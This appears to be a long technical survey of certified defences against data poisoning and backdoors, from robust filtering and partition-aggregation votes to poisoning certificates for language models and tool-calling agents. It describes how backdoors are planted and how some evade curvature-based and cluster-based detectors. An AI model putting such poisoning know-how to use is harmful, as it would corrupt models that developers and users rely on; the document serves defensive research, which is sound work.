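For most defenders, the number of examples the filter needs is a bigger problem than the factor of 1.7. Its guarantee requires about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which is 4 million for $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The car maker from the previous section has 50,000 photos, which at the same $\varepsilon$ is enough for only about 125 numbers per photo. It would therefore have to compress the photos heavily before filtering, with a program that the attacker hasn't influenced.

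The guarantee also assumes that the defender knows the variance of clean data in every direction, and pixels in real photos don't all have a variance of 1. A defender who knows the true variances and correlations can rescale the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction. Estimating them from poisoned data takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, or 40 billion in this case. If the defender knows only that no variance exceeds 1, a version of the filter still works, but its error grows like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is about 0.22 when 5% of the data is poisoned. No method can improve on that by more than a constant factor under this weaker assumption.

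Computation is less of a problem. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) notes that the filter only has to find the direction of greatest variance repeatedly, which is a routine calculation. Diakonikolas and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop. With 10% noise and 100 to 400 dimensions, the filter's error was almost identical to that of averaging only the clean points. A direct implementation of the theory deleted no outliers in many realistic cases, so they tuned the cut-off until the filter discarded roughly a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data. This tuning is a heuristic, so the good results come from a more aggressive filter than the one in the proof.

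The researchers also tested the filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. In the original study, a two-dimensional plot of these data resembled a map of Europe. Adding noise destroyed the resemblance. The filter largely restored it, but also removed real people's data, particularly those of people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset included only four people from Turkey, who were statistical outliers.

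A filter may delete photos of snow, accidents or roadworks because they are rare in a dataset of road photos. The model would then do worse in the conditions where mistakes are most dangerous, though its average accuracy would barely change.

### From averages to trained models

*Sever* (2018) applies the same idea to training. A developer could run the filter on the gradients at every training step, but that is slow. Sever runs it only when training has settled:

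1. Train on all the current data with any standard program, until the average gradient is close to zero.
2. Compute each example's gradient at that point and apply the spectral filter to these gradients.
3. If the filter deletes examples, train again on the rest. If it finds no suspicious direction, return the model.

Poisoned examples can affect where training stops only by shifting the average gradient in some direction. A large shift adds variance in that direction, which the filter detects. If the filter finds nothing when training stops, the average gradient of the clean data must also be close to zero, with length at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of clean gradients in any direction.

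Under some conditions on the data, a linear regression model with a near-zero gradient is close to the best one, but a neural network with a near-zero gradient can still be poor. The method also needs too much data to be practical for large models. For a small network with $d$ = 10 million parameters, estimating even one average gradient to within $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ takes about $d/\varepsilon$ examples, or 200 million if 5% of the data is poisoned.

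A more basic limitation is that Sever's guarantee covers only the average loss on clean data. A lane detector that drives well on ordinary roads but swerves at two cones has a low average loss, so it could fully satisfy the theorem. Backdoors may also need very little poison. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) cites a backdoor in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, that took 400 poisoned examples among 400 million. At that rate $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.001, so even if the theorem applied to CLIP, a backdoor could work despite a nearly perfect bound on the average gradient.

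### A bound on a classifier's error

The theorems so far leave out constant factors, so they don't give a developer an error rate for a particular dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues wanted actual numbers. Their defender first deletes every example outside a permitted region $F$, such as all points too far from the centre of their class, and then trains a two-class linear classifier. The attacker adds poisoned examples equal to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $n$ clean ones. For any parameters $\theta$, let

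$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and the sum runs over the clean examples. The second term is the most that poison can add to the loss of this particular model, which happens when the attacker puts every poisoned example at the permitted point where the model does worst.

The defender picks the parameters with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. That total, divided by $n$, can't exceed $U(\theta)$ for any $\theta$, because $\theta$ was one of the options. Since losses are never negative, the loss on the clean data, divided by $n$, can't exceed $U(\theta)$ either. Every $\theta$ therefore gives a valid bound, and the algorithm searches for the lowest. It alternates between finding the worst permitted point for the current model and adjusting the model to handle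 that point better. The points it finds form a real attack, so the developer can compare the bound with damage an attacker could do.

The bound is approximate because it uses the loss on clean training data in place of the loss on new data, and assumes that the filter deletes few useful clean examples. It also requires a convex loss, so it does not apply to neural networks.

The results of filtering with the true class centres depended heavily on the dataset. On the handwritten digits from the opening section, the certified error was 7% at 30% poison, and the best attack found produced an error of 4%. On photos of dogs and fish, the certified error was at most 10%. On film reviews, however, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, which left the attacker plenty of room to place poison within the region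 the filter permitted.

These certificates did not carry over to a filter that learned the centres from poisoned data. The error then reached 22% on dogs and fish and, as already mentioned, 40% on digits. Part of the filter discarded examples that lay too far along the line between the two centres. The attacker's poison shifted one estimated centre, which turned the line and let through points that the original filter would have rejected. Both datasets were still safe with 5% poison or less.

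Steinhardt and colleagues concluded that a filter must itself resist poisoning. The spectral filter is a natural way to estimate the centres, but its proof assumes a small $\varepsilon$ and data of a known shape, and a set of digit images with 30% poison is unlikely to meet either condition. Steinhardt and colleagues present their bounds as a way to compare defences at the design stage, since computing them requires a clean dataset.

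### Attackers who adapt while the model learns

All these proofs assume a fixed dataset that the attacker has finished poisoning before training begins. But many deployed systems keep learning from their users, as Microsoft's Tay did. Bose and Lessard (2025) argue in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that an attacker who can watch the model change and respond may do much more damage, and they derive certificates for this case.

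ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* covers models that update their parameters after every data point. Each point has a fixed probability of coming from an attacker who knows the current parameters. The certificate is an upper limit on the loss that such an attacker can cause. The developer chooses the settings of the update rule to keep both this limit and the ordinary loss low. The defence makes each update less sensitive to any one point, without deleting any data.

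The published test is small. It used 50 Gaussian distributions, 10 of them to tune the defence, and measured how well the defence estimated the mean under attack. The defence did much better than an undefended learner at several learning rates and poison levels. ServiceNow expects the approach to extend to classifiers and to the reward models that developers train on human feedback, where adaptive attackers are a real concern, but estimating the mean of a Gaussian is a very different task. The tuning also assumes that the data in use will resemble the tuning distributions, so this method too depends on what clean data look like.

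### Poison that leaves no trace

Backdoor detectors, like the spectral filter, often look for a direction in which something is abnormal. Attacks built to avoid separate clusters in a model's internal representations have already defeated several of these detectors. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) proves that a backdoor can work without producing any such signal in the curvature of the trained model's loss, meaning how sharply the loss bends as the input changes. A backdoor might be expected to make this curvature unusually strong in the direction of its trigger.

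The proof concerns kernel regression, a method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples, and which Granziol uses as a model of very wide neural networks. Suppose the attacker plants $m$ nearly identical examples with the label $y_t$ in a training set of $n$. Let $r$ be the distance between these examples and the input that the attacker wants misread, $\ell$ the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar, and $\lambda$ the strength of the usual penalty against overfitting. When $r$ is much smaller than $\ell$,

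$$\text{effect} \approx y_t\,\frac{m}{m + n\lambda}, \qquad \text{curvature} \approx \frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\text{effect})^2$$

The effect grows with the number of poisoned examples and hardly depends on $r$, but the curvature shrinks in proportion to $r^2$. With $\ell = 1$, the curvature is 1% of the squared effect at $r = 0.1$ and only 0.01% at $r = 0.01$, where the normal curvature of a clean model would easily hide it.

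In experiments on small photos with a 110-layer network, backdoors started to work at poison levels too low for the trigger to show up in the curvature. This result applies only to curvature, so a filter on the data themselves might still catch the poison. It also assumes that the planted examples dominate the model's behaviour near the trigger.

Granziol also studies a defence that adds a penalty to training whenever small changes in the input change the loss a lot. The penalty provably weakens this kind of poison, but it doesn't give the developer a certified radius. Strengthening the penalty also provably makes the model fit its training data less well, and in the experiments it always lowered accuracy on new images. The penalty worked much better when combined with data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of images, although augmentation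 did little by itself.

Khaddaj and colleagues' point in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, that detection needs assumptions, applies to every such signal, because a backdoor can look exactly like a natural feature. Suppose 1,400 of the car maker's 50,000 photos show two cones beside a lane that bends left. A hostile annotation firm may have planted them. Or they may be honest photos from a region where road crews put out two cones to mark a diversion to the left. Both histories produce exactly the same dataset, so any filter that works from the dataset alone must treat them the same way. If it deletes the photos, it throws away real road scenes in the honest case, and if it keeps them, it lets in the backdoor in the other. More computing power wouldn't help. (When attackers control the model's parameters as well, cryptography sets further limits on detection.)

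A defender can only settle the question with information from outside the dataset, such as records of where each photo was taken or a small collection of photos from a trusted source. Lukas and Kerschbaum repaired backdoored image classifiers using trusted examples equal to 1% of the training set for small images and 2.5% for ImageNet, with a loss of at most 2 percentage points of accuracy. They also found that using more poison makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. These results cover only the attacks they tested and come with no certificate. For the car maker, 1% to 2.5% would be 500 to 1,250 photos, few enough for its own staff to take and label.

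## Splitting the data and taking a vote

The proof for a vote among separately trained models, unlike a filter's, needs no assumption about what clean data look like, because a poisoned example, however harmful, can corrupt only the models trained on it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the simplest form of this idea, training one model on each shard of the data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* still describes votes over shards as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning.

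### How the vote works

The developer chooses a number of shards, $k$, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a whole number that a fixed rule derives from the example's content. Divide it by $k$ and use the remainder as the shard number. For images, Levine and Feizi's rule simply adds up the pixel values. With 250 shards, a photo whose pixels add up to 1,203,417 goes to shard 167.
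2. Train one base model on each shard, using nothing from the other shards.
3. To classify a new input, run all $k$ base models on it and return the class with the most votes. If classes tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed list.

The shard number must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned photos to shards in turn, an attacker could insert one photo at the start of the list and shift all the others into different shards, which would change every base model. With a hash, adding or deleting a photo changes only one shard.

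### From votes to a certificate

Identical shards produce identical base models, so an attacker who adds or deletes $r$ examples can change at most $r$ votes. The most damaging change moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The certified radius is therefore half the lead, rounded down:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $t$ is 0 if the winner would also win a tie between them and 1 if it would lose. (If several classes are close behind the winner, the smallest result counts.)

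Suppose 250 base models classify a frame from the lane camera, and 150 vote for "left bend", 60 for "straight" and 40 for "right bend". The lead is 90, so the radius is 45. If an attacker corrupts 45 models and switches their votes from "left bend" to "straight", both classes have 105 votes, and "left bend" still wins if it comes first in the list. If "straight" comes first, the radius is 44.

Replacing a photo can count as two changes, because the new photo usually has a different pixel sum and goes to another shard. A radius of 45 therefore covers up to 45 additions and deletions in any combination, but only 22 replacements. Flipping a label counts as one change if the hash ignores labels, because the photo stays in the same shard.

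The proof treats every altered shard as lost, so it covers wrong labels, clean-label tricks such as the shrinking image, and backdoors. Computing the radius takes almost no extra work because the system has already counted the votes, so checking it on every live frame is practical.

### What the proof assumes

Training must be deterministic, so that the same shard always gives the same model. Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each shard before training and fixed the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. They used a different seed for each shard to make the base models' mistakes less alike. A reviewer can check that training is deterministic by training a few shards twice and comparing the parameters.

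The proof also requires that the attacker cannot move honest examples between shards or influence several base models with one example. An attacker who knows the hash can design each poisoned photo to land in a different shard, but the proof already assumes this worst case. The main danger is anything that the base models share. Levine and Feizi found an example in training code they had taken from earlier work. It rescaled the pixels with constants computed from the whole training set, so one poisoned image could have slightly affected every model. They changed the code to compute the constants separately for each shard. Tuning the training settings on the full dataset would create a similar problem.

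Both conditions concern the developer's own code, so they are much easier to check than a filter's assumptions about clean data. The shards must also hold enough data for the base models to learn from. If they don't, the certificates remain true but are less useful because their radii shrink. The developer will see this when testing on clean images.

### What the vote costs

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on two standard image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. The total training time is the time per shard on a single graphics processor multiplied by the number of shards.

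| Dataset | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Largest budget with 50% certified accuracy | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
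| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5.0 hours |

Each image goes to only one model, so in principle the total training work stays about the same however many shards there are. In practice, every training run has some fixed overhead, so using more shards takes longer. Going from 50 to 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10 multiplied the number of models by 20 but the total training time by only four. The runs are independent, so a developer with several processors can do them in parallel.

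The defence is more demanding when the system is in use. A lane detector would have to keep all 250 models in memory and run each of them on every frame.

The other large drawback is lower accuracy. On MNIST, 3,000 models that are each right only half the time still produce a vote that is right 93% of the time, because their mistakes are spread over many wrong digits. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, an ordinary network trained on all 50,000 photos gets more than 90% right, and splitting them into even 50 shards lowers accuracy by over 20 percentage points. Accuracy can also drop suddenly as the number of shards grows. On a set of 39,209 photos of German traffic signs, it was 89% with 50 shards and 56% with 100.

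More shards can still be worthwhile for a large budget. A vote among $k$ models can't certify more than $k/2$ changes, so 50 shards give no certificates beyond 25 changes. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, measured the plain vote on CIFAR-10. At 10 changes, certified accuracy was 46% with 50 shards and 44% with 250. At 20 changes, it was 19% with 50 shards and 34% with 250. The defender should therefore settle the budget first, then find the number of shards that gives the best certified accuracy at that budget.

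The results are far better if the attacker can only flip labels. The images are then trustworthy, so all the base models can share a feature extractor (a network that turns an image into a short list of useful numbers) trained on all the images without their labels. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, this version of the vote was 89% accurate and certified half of the test images against 392 flipped labels. Certificates that use information from inside the base models can do even better with only ten shards. But if the attacker can also change images, one poisoned image could affect the shared extractor and therefore every vote.

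### Getting more from the votes

The plain certificate assumes that every poisoned example turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation makes this worst case harder for the attacker to achieve. The developer splits the data into $kd$ small buckets and trains $kd$ base models, each on $d$ buckets, so each model still learns from $1/k$ of the data. A poisoned example now reaches $d$ models, but some of them may already vote for the runner-up, and the attacker gains nothing by corrupting those.

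To compute the radius, the system scores each bucket by how much corrupting it could reduce the winner's lead. Each model trained on that bucket adds 2 to the score if it votes for the winner, 1 if it votes for a third class and 0 if it votes for the runner-up. The radius is the number of buckets the attacker can corrupt, starting with the highest-scoring, before their combined score exceeds the lead.

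With $k = 250$ and $d = 16$, there are 4,000 base models. If the votes on the lane frame split in the same proportions as before, they are 2,400, 960 and 640, and the lead is 1,440. If there are enough buckets whose 16 models all vote for the winner, poisoning each one takes 32 off the lead and the radius is 45 again. If the models on every bucket split in the same proportions as all 4,000 models, poisoning each bucket takes off about 22 and the radius is 66. Real cases fall in between. This method requires 16 times as much training and 16 times as many models to run for each answer.

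*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) improved the certificates without extra training. The plain vote makes no use of models that vote for a third class. In a run-off, the first round picks the top two classes, and each model then votes for whichever of the two it scored higher. In the original example with 250 models, suppose 28 of the 40 models that voted "right bend" scored "left bend" above "straight". The second round is then 178 to 72, and half the lead rises from 45 to 53.

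The certificate also has to cover the attacker's other ways of changing the result. The attacker could eliminate "left bend" in the first round by pushing both other classes past it. That would take at least 67 corrupted models here, because each one can reduce the two leads, of 90 and 110, by at most three votes in total. The attacker could also lift "right bend" into second place, if it would do better against "left bend" than "straight" does. The certified radius is one less than the smallest number of corrupted models that any of these attacks needs. Rezaei and colleagues compute it with a short dynamic program, which builds the answer up from smaller cases.

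The run-off raised the plain vote's certified accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points on MNIST and 3.1 on CIFAR-10. With 50 shards on CIFAR-10 and an attack budget of 15 or more, it beat Finite Aggregation, which used 32 times as much training. Accuracy without an attack fell slightly because the second round also counts the votes of models whose first choice was neither finalist. The run-off can't help when there are only two classes.

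Rezaei and colleagues also tested an anonymous reviewer's suggestion to train several models on each shard with different seeds and average their scores into a single vote. A poisoned example can still affect only one vote, and each vote is more reliable. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, using results from both groups.

| Method | Base models | Certified accuracy at budget 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
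|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, 50 shards | 50 | 46.4% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain vote, 250 shards | 250 | 44.3% | 34.0% | 19.0% | 13.6% |
| Finite Aggregation | 4,000 | 46.5% | 37.6% | 22.0% | 15.8% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 4,000 | 48.3% | 40.7% | 26.4% | 20.5% |
| 250 shards, 16 models each, with run-off | 4,000 | 46.9% | 39.5% | 25.5% | 19.8% |

Training the 4,000 models for Finite Aggregation took about 47 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 3 hours for 250 models. If a system has to answer quickly, the run-off on 250 models is probably the only one of these refinements worth using.

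Rezaei and colleagues report one much larger gain. On CIFAR-10, with 50 shards and a budget of 20, certified accuracy rose from 27% to 48% when they averaged 32 models per shard instead of 16. This result needs some caution, because the same doubling on traffic signs always changed the result by less than half a point, and it is hard to see why it should matter so much more on CIFAR-10.

### Random subsamples instead of shards

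Bagging is an older way to combine models. The developer draws many random subsamples of the training set, trains a base model on each and takes a vote. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a certificate for it. If an attacker replaces $r$ of $n$ examples, a random subsample of $m$ examples avoids all of them with probability $(1 - r/n)^m$. The prediction is safe as long as

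$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^m < \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of all possible subsamples whose models vote for the winner and the runner-up. Jia and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible without assumptions about how the base models learn.

With 50,000 photos, subsamples of 200, and shares of 60% and 24% as in the lane example, the radius is 49 replacements, more than twice the plain vote's 22. But nobody can train a model on every possible subsample, so the developer must estimate the shares. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and required 99.9% confidence that all their certificates for 10,000 test images were correct. At that standard, the developer could rely only on shares of about 51% and 32%, and the radius would drop to about 24.

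The small chance of error is a problem for a system in continuous use. The lane camera would produce 10,000 frames in less than six minutes. Wang and colleagues prefer deterministic votes because errors accumulate as the number of predictions grows. An advantage of bagging is that it works with base models whose training is random.

Wang and colleagues also report that, at a budget of 10, the plain vote certifies 46% of CIFAR-10 images and bagging less than 40%. This comparison is a little unfair to bagging, because a replacement counts as one change in its certificate but as two in the plain vote's. On MNIST, bagging certified 91.1% of images against 100 changes of any kind, including replacements. The plain vote with 1,200 shards needs a budget of 200 to cover 100 replacements, and at that budget it certified 86.5%. The base models were different, but bagging is still worth considering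 for a defender who expects replacements.

Jia and colleagues got much better certificates on CIFAR-10 when their base models used features from a network already trained on ImageNet. That network has to be clean, so the defender is again trusting a supplier.

### Certifying many predictions together

All these certificates cover one input at a time, as if the attacker could use the whole budget on it. As with the ten lane photos earlier, there may be no single poisoned dataset that changes every uncertified prediction, so certified accuracy may be below the lowest accuracy an attacker can cause.

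In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) compute a collective certificate, which is an upper bound on how many predictions in a test set a single poisoned dataset can change. They find it with an integer program that chooses which examples to corrupt, within the attacker's budget, to change the most predictions. Solving this program exactly is NP-hard, so they split the test set into small groups, solve each group separately and add up the results. The computing time then grows only in proportion to the size of the test set, but the bound is looser because the calculation allows a different attack on each group. With groups of one, the method is the same as certifying each input separately.

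They also observe that in ordinary bagging a single example may land in many subsamples by chance, which gives an attacker who corrupts it a lot of influence. Their hash bagging instead uses several hash functions to draw the subsamples, so each example enters at most one subsample per function and the same data always produce the same subsamples.

A collective certificate can help only slightly when the attacker's poisoning budget is very small. Wang and colleagues found that with 50 shards on CIFAR-10 and a single poisoned example, it raised guaranteed accuracy from 67.9% to 68.8%. The gain should be larger when the attacker has to spread a bigger budget over many inputs.

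A collective certificate is the right guarantee when an attacker wants to ruin a spam filter's overall accuracy. A car maker has more reason to worry about a wrong prediction at one particular bend in the road, so the radius of each individual prediction matters there.

### How far any defence can go

The Lethal Dose Conjecture, which Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggests that certified accuracies are this low because the task is hard to defend, not because voting is a poor method. Suppose the most data-efficient learning method needs $n$ clean examples to get a certain input right. The conjecture is that with a training set of $N$ examples, no defence can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisoned ones on that input, up to a constant factor. Beyond that, an attacker who knows how clean data are distributed, and who can both add and remove examples,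 can reduce the model to guessing.

Suppose one photo in 200 shows what a rare road sign means. A learner then needs about 200 photos to expect one example of the sign, so $n$ is about 200. A set of $N = 50{,}000$ photos contains about 250 examples, and an attacker who replaces them all can make the sign appear to mean the opposite. No learner could then tell the poisoned set from a clean one collected in a country where the sign does mean the opposite. The lethal dose is therefore about 250, which is $N/n$.

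Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in three idealised settings. In the easiest, the learner already knows how the inputs divide into $k$ groups and only has to learn each group's label. It needs on the order of $k$ examples, and poisoning a share of about $1/k$ defeats any defence. In the hardest, the learner has to memorise $m$ unrelated inputs one by one, and the same results hold with $m$ in place of $k$. In the third, the classes follow Gaussian distributions, as in the theory of filtering, and the learner needs more examples when the nearest classes are harder to tell apart. The proofs don't cover deep networks that learn from real photos, and they exclude methods that ignore the training data, such as one that always gives the same answer.

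If the conjecture is true, the plain vote is close to optimal. A developer who makes each shard just large enough for the best learner has about $N/n$ shards, and the vote tolerates a constant fraction of that number. In the road-sign example, the vote could tolerate up to 125 changes, but only if nearly every base model was right. However, the conjecture does not determine the constant factors, which matter a great deal in practice.

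It also suggests looking for improvement in base models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on automatically altered copies of the images. Their base models for CIFAR-10 then matched the earlier accuracy with half the data, so they could double the number of shards, which roughly doubled the budget at a given certified accuracy. On traffic signs, the budget more than tripled. They also trained each model for three to five times as many passes through its data, so the gains required extra computation.

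The conjecture is about attacks on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the power of attacks meant to degrade the whole model, since one poisoned set may not be able to corrupt many different inputs at once. Collective certificates are based on the same observation.

A defender can also avoid the limit by choosing a different threat model. The conjecture assumes that the attacker can alter examples anywhere in the dataset. The car maker that sorted whole annotation firms into three shards faced an attacker with access to only one firm's work, so it could tolerate 2,000 bad photos from that firm. If a lane model needs hundreds of photos, $N/n$ would allow far fewer.

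### Limiting the attack in time

When data arrive continuously, an attack can be measured in time instead. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) limit either an attack's earliness (how long before the end of data collection it began) or its duration (the time from the first poisoned example to the last), but not the number of poisoned examples.

Temporal aggregation trains a new base model in each period, such as a month, on the data from the last $n$ periods. The system then takes a vote among the $k$ most recent models. Suppose there are 24 monthly models, each trained on a single month of data, and the attack began at most eight months ago. The attacker can have corrupted only the eight newest models, so the answer is safe if it leads by at least eight votes among the 16 older ones, or nine if it would lose a tie. A vote of 13 to 3 among the older models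 would be enough.

If an attack has a limited duration, the system has to check every stretch of time in which it could have happened. A six-month attack can corrupt six consecutive models if each learns from one month of data, but eight if each learns from three months, because the training periods overlap.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on the task of sorting 191,939 dated headlines from the news site HuffPost into 41 categories. They simulated monthly updates over almost six years. An undefended model was right 54% of the time. With 24 monthly models, accuracy fell only slightly, and a sizeable share of the predictions had certificates against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

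Training takes little compute, because a developer who already updates the model every month trains only one new model each time and keeps the old ones. In this experiment, all the base models also shared a pretrained language model as their feature extractor, so the system had to run this compute-heavy part only once per headline. As with bagging on ImageNet features, the guarantee doesn't cover poison in the shared extractor.

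However, older models can be out of date. When Wang and Feizi trained on only the latest month, accuracy on world news was 59%. With the latest twelve months, it was 26%, although the longer period helped for travel stories. Including older models in the vote makes it robust to longer attacks but more dependent on outdated models.

The proof also requires timestamps that the attacker can't forge. It still holds if an attacker deletes an honest example and uploads it again later, but not if they can give a new example an old date. Developers therefore can't rely on a publication date that the author can edit, but they can use their own record of when they first collected each item, provided nobody can tamper with it. The defence suits short attacks like the one on Tay, but it gives no protection against someone who has been adding poisoned examples steadily for years.

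## Voting certificates for language models

The votes in the previous section pick one label from a short list. A language model instead writes its answer token by token, and each token depends on all those before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) shows what a vote over shards can still prove about such text.

### Why a vote on one label is not enough

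Suppose 20 models vote on every token of a laboratory instruction and produce "Add 2.3g of copper sulphate". The certificate for the "3" might hold against up to four poisoned training examples, but only if "Add 2." still comes before it. If two poisoned examples are enough to change "Add" to "Pipette", the certificate for the "3" no longer applies.

Voting on whole answers would avoid this, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Models that agree on the substance will still word it differently, so most answers would get a single vote and none would have a lead.

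Language models have so many possible outputs that preventing every change is very different from preventing a harmful one. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two properties. An answer is stable at a given budget if no poisoned dataset within that budget changes any of its tokens. It is valid if no such dataset can make the model produce a given harmful output. If poison changes "You should clean the surface" to "To clean the surface", the answer isn't stable, but the change is harmless. A defender who wants to rule out the advice "mix bleach with ammonia" needs validity.

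The defender has to list the harmful outputs in advance, though, and "combine ammonia and bleach" is a different output from the one above. Validity is more practical for an agent that calls software tools, because the agent chooses from a limited number of tools.

### Counting the votes for a harmful token

Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, computes how many models an attacker must corrupt to make one particular token win. Suppose 20 models vote on an agent's next command, and "delete" would be harmful:

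| Command | Votes | After 4 corrupted models | After 5 corrupted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| search | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| list | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| delete | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Two corrupted models can change the winner by moving two votes from "read" to "search", so the certified radius for stability is 1. Making "delete" win takes five corrupted models. The attacker's best plan is to take each vote from whichever command leads and give it to "delete". Taking three votes from "read" brings it level with "search", and the attacker then has to reduce both. With four corrupted models, "search" is ahead.

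In general, let $v_c$ be the votes for token $c$ and $v_t$ those for the harmful token $t$. With $r$ corrupted models, the harmful token has $v_t + r$ votes, and every other token must have fewer. If the harmful token loses ties, the attacker needs the smallest $r$ for which

$$\sum_{c \neq t} \max\big(0,\; v_c - (v_t + r - 1)\big) \le r$$

The left side is the number of votes that the attacker has to take away from the other tokens. For $r = 4$ it is 7, which is too many, and for $r = 5$ it is exactly 5. The certified radius against "delete" is therefore 4. (Ghitu and Wicker define the radius as the smallest budget that could succeed, which is 5 here.)

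### From one token to a conversation

To certify a longer text, the models vote on one token, add the winner to every model's input, and vote again. If the first token has a radius of at least 3, no three poisoned examples can change it, so the vote on the second token starts from the same text with or without the attack. If the second token also has a radius of at least 3, the same is true of the vote on the third, and so on. The radius of a passage is therefore the smallest radius of any token in it. If four tokens have radii of 6, 4, 9 and 2, the whole passage has a radius of 2, and the first three tokens have a radius of 4.

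For validity, the defender gives the models the beginning of the harmful text and computes whether an attacker could make them continue it. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest radius over all positions. This is stricter than necessary for blocking the full text, because an attacker who fails at any one position cannot produce it.

Token-by-token voting is slow because every model has to finish a token before any can start the next. With phrase-level certificates, each model writes several tokens alone and the vote is on the whole phrase, so the models wait for each other less often. Validity checks also need fewer calls. Checking a harmful text of 60 tokens with 20 models takes 1,200 calls with token-by-token voting, but 240 with phrases of five tokens. But longer phrases spread the votes across more candidates. Ghitu and Wicker suggest phrases of 5 to 20 tokens.

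In their tests with five-token phrases, later phrases often had larger radii than earlier ones because the models drifted into stock refusals such as "I can't help you with that". They add that little data per shard makes this worse. A large radius can therefore indicate a bland answer.

A multi-turn certificate covers several prompts together, like the collective certificates for image classifiers. An attack counts as successful only if the model gives the harmful answer at every turn, including after a follow-up such as "Are you sure?". The attacker has to spread the budget over several turns, which makes the attack harder, so the certified budget can be larger. The system has to solve an integer program as well as run all the models. This definition of a successful attack may suit a chatbot that gives advice, but not an agent that can transfer money, because the agent can do the damage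 in one turn.

### An agent that chooses tools

Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on 50,000 examples of agents calling 150 different tools. They split the examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on each shard. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Any valid tool call other than the one the agent had chosen counted as harmful.

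| System | Correct tool | Median radius | Share of the data | Response time on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One untuned model | 40% | none | none | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 models, all layers tuned | 67% | 249 | 0.5% | 150 seconds |
| 500 models, last 3 layers tuned | 54% | 163 | 0.33% | about 25 seconds |

With 500 models, the radius can't exceed about 250, so a median of 249 means the models were almost unanimous on at least half of the test prompts. That is impressive for models each trained on 100 examples. But because all other calls counted as harmful, this test hardly differs from certifying the choice of tool with the basic vote. Targeted Partition Aggregation is more useful when only a few calls are dangerous.

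Training took little compute, and Ghitu and Wicker put training and deployment together at under two hours on one processor. The problem is response time. Because the models run one after another, each call takes 150 seconds, 500 times as long as with one model. An agent that files reports overnight could perhaps wait that long, but a chatbot couldn't. Getting back to 0.3 seconds would take hundreds of processors working in parallel. Tuning only the last three layers makes the system up to 5.9 times faster, since the 13 layers before them are identical in every model and need to run only once, but it also loses about half of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning and makes the models agree less.

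The accuracy cost of splitting the data is unknown, because Ghitu and Wicker give no figure for one model tuned on all 50,000 examples.

### Preference data

For preference data, they used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on the marked pairs of answers. They split a public Anthropic dataset into 20 shards and tested three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives results for the largest, Qwen1.5-4B.

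| Guarantee | Budget 1 | Budget 5 | Budget 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token stable, plain vote | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% |
| First token stable, with run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% |
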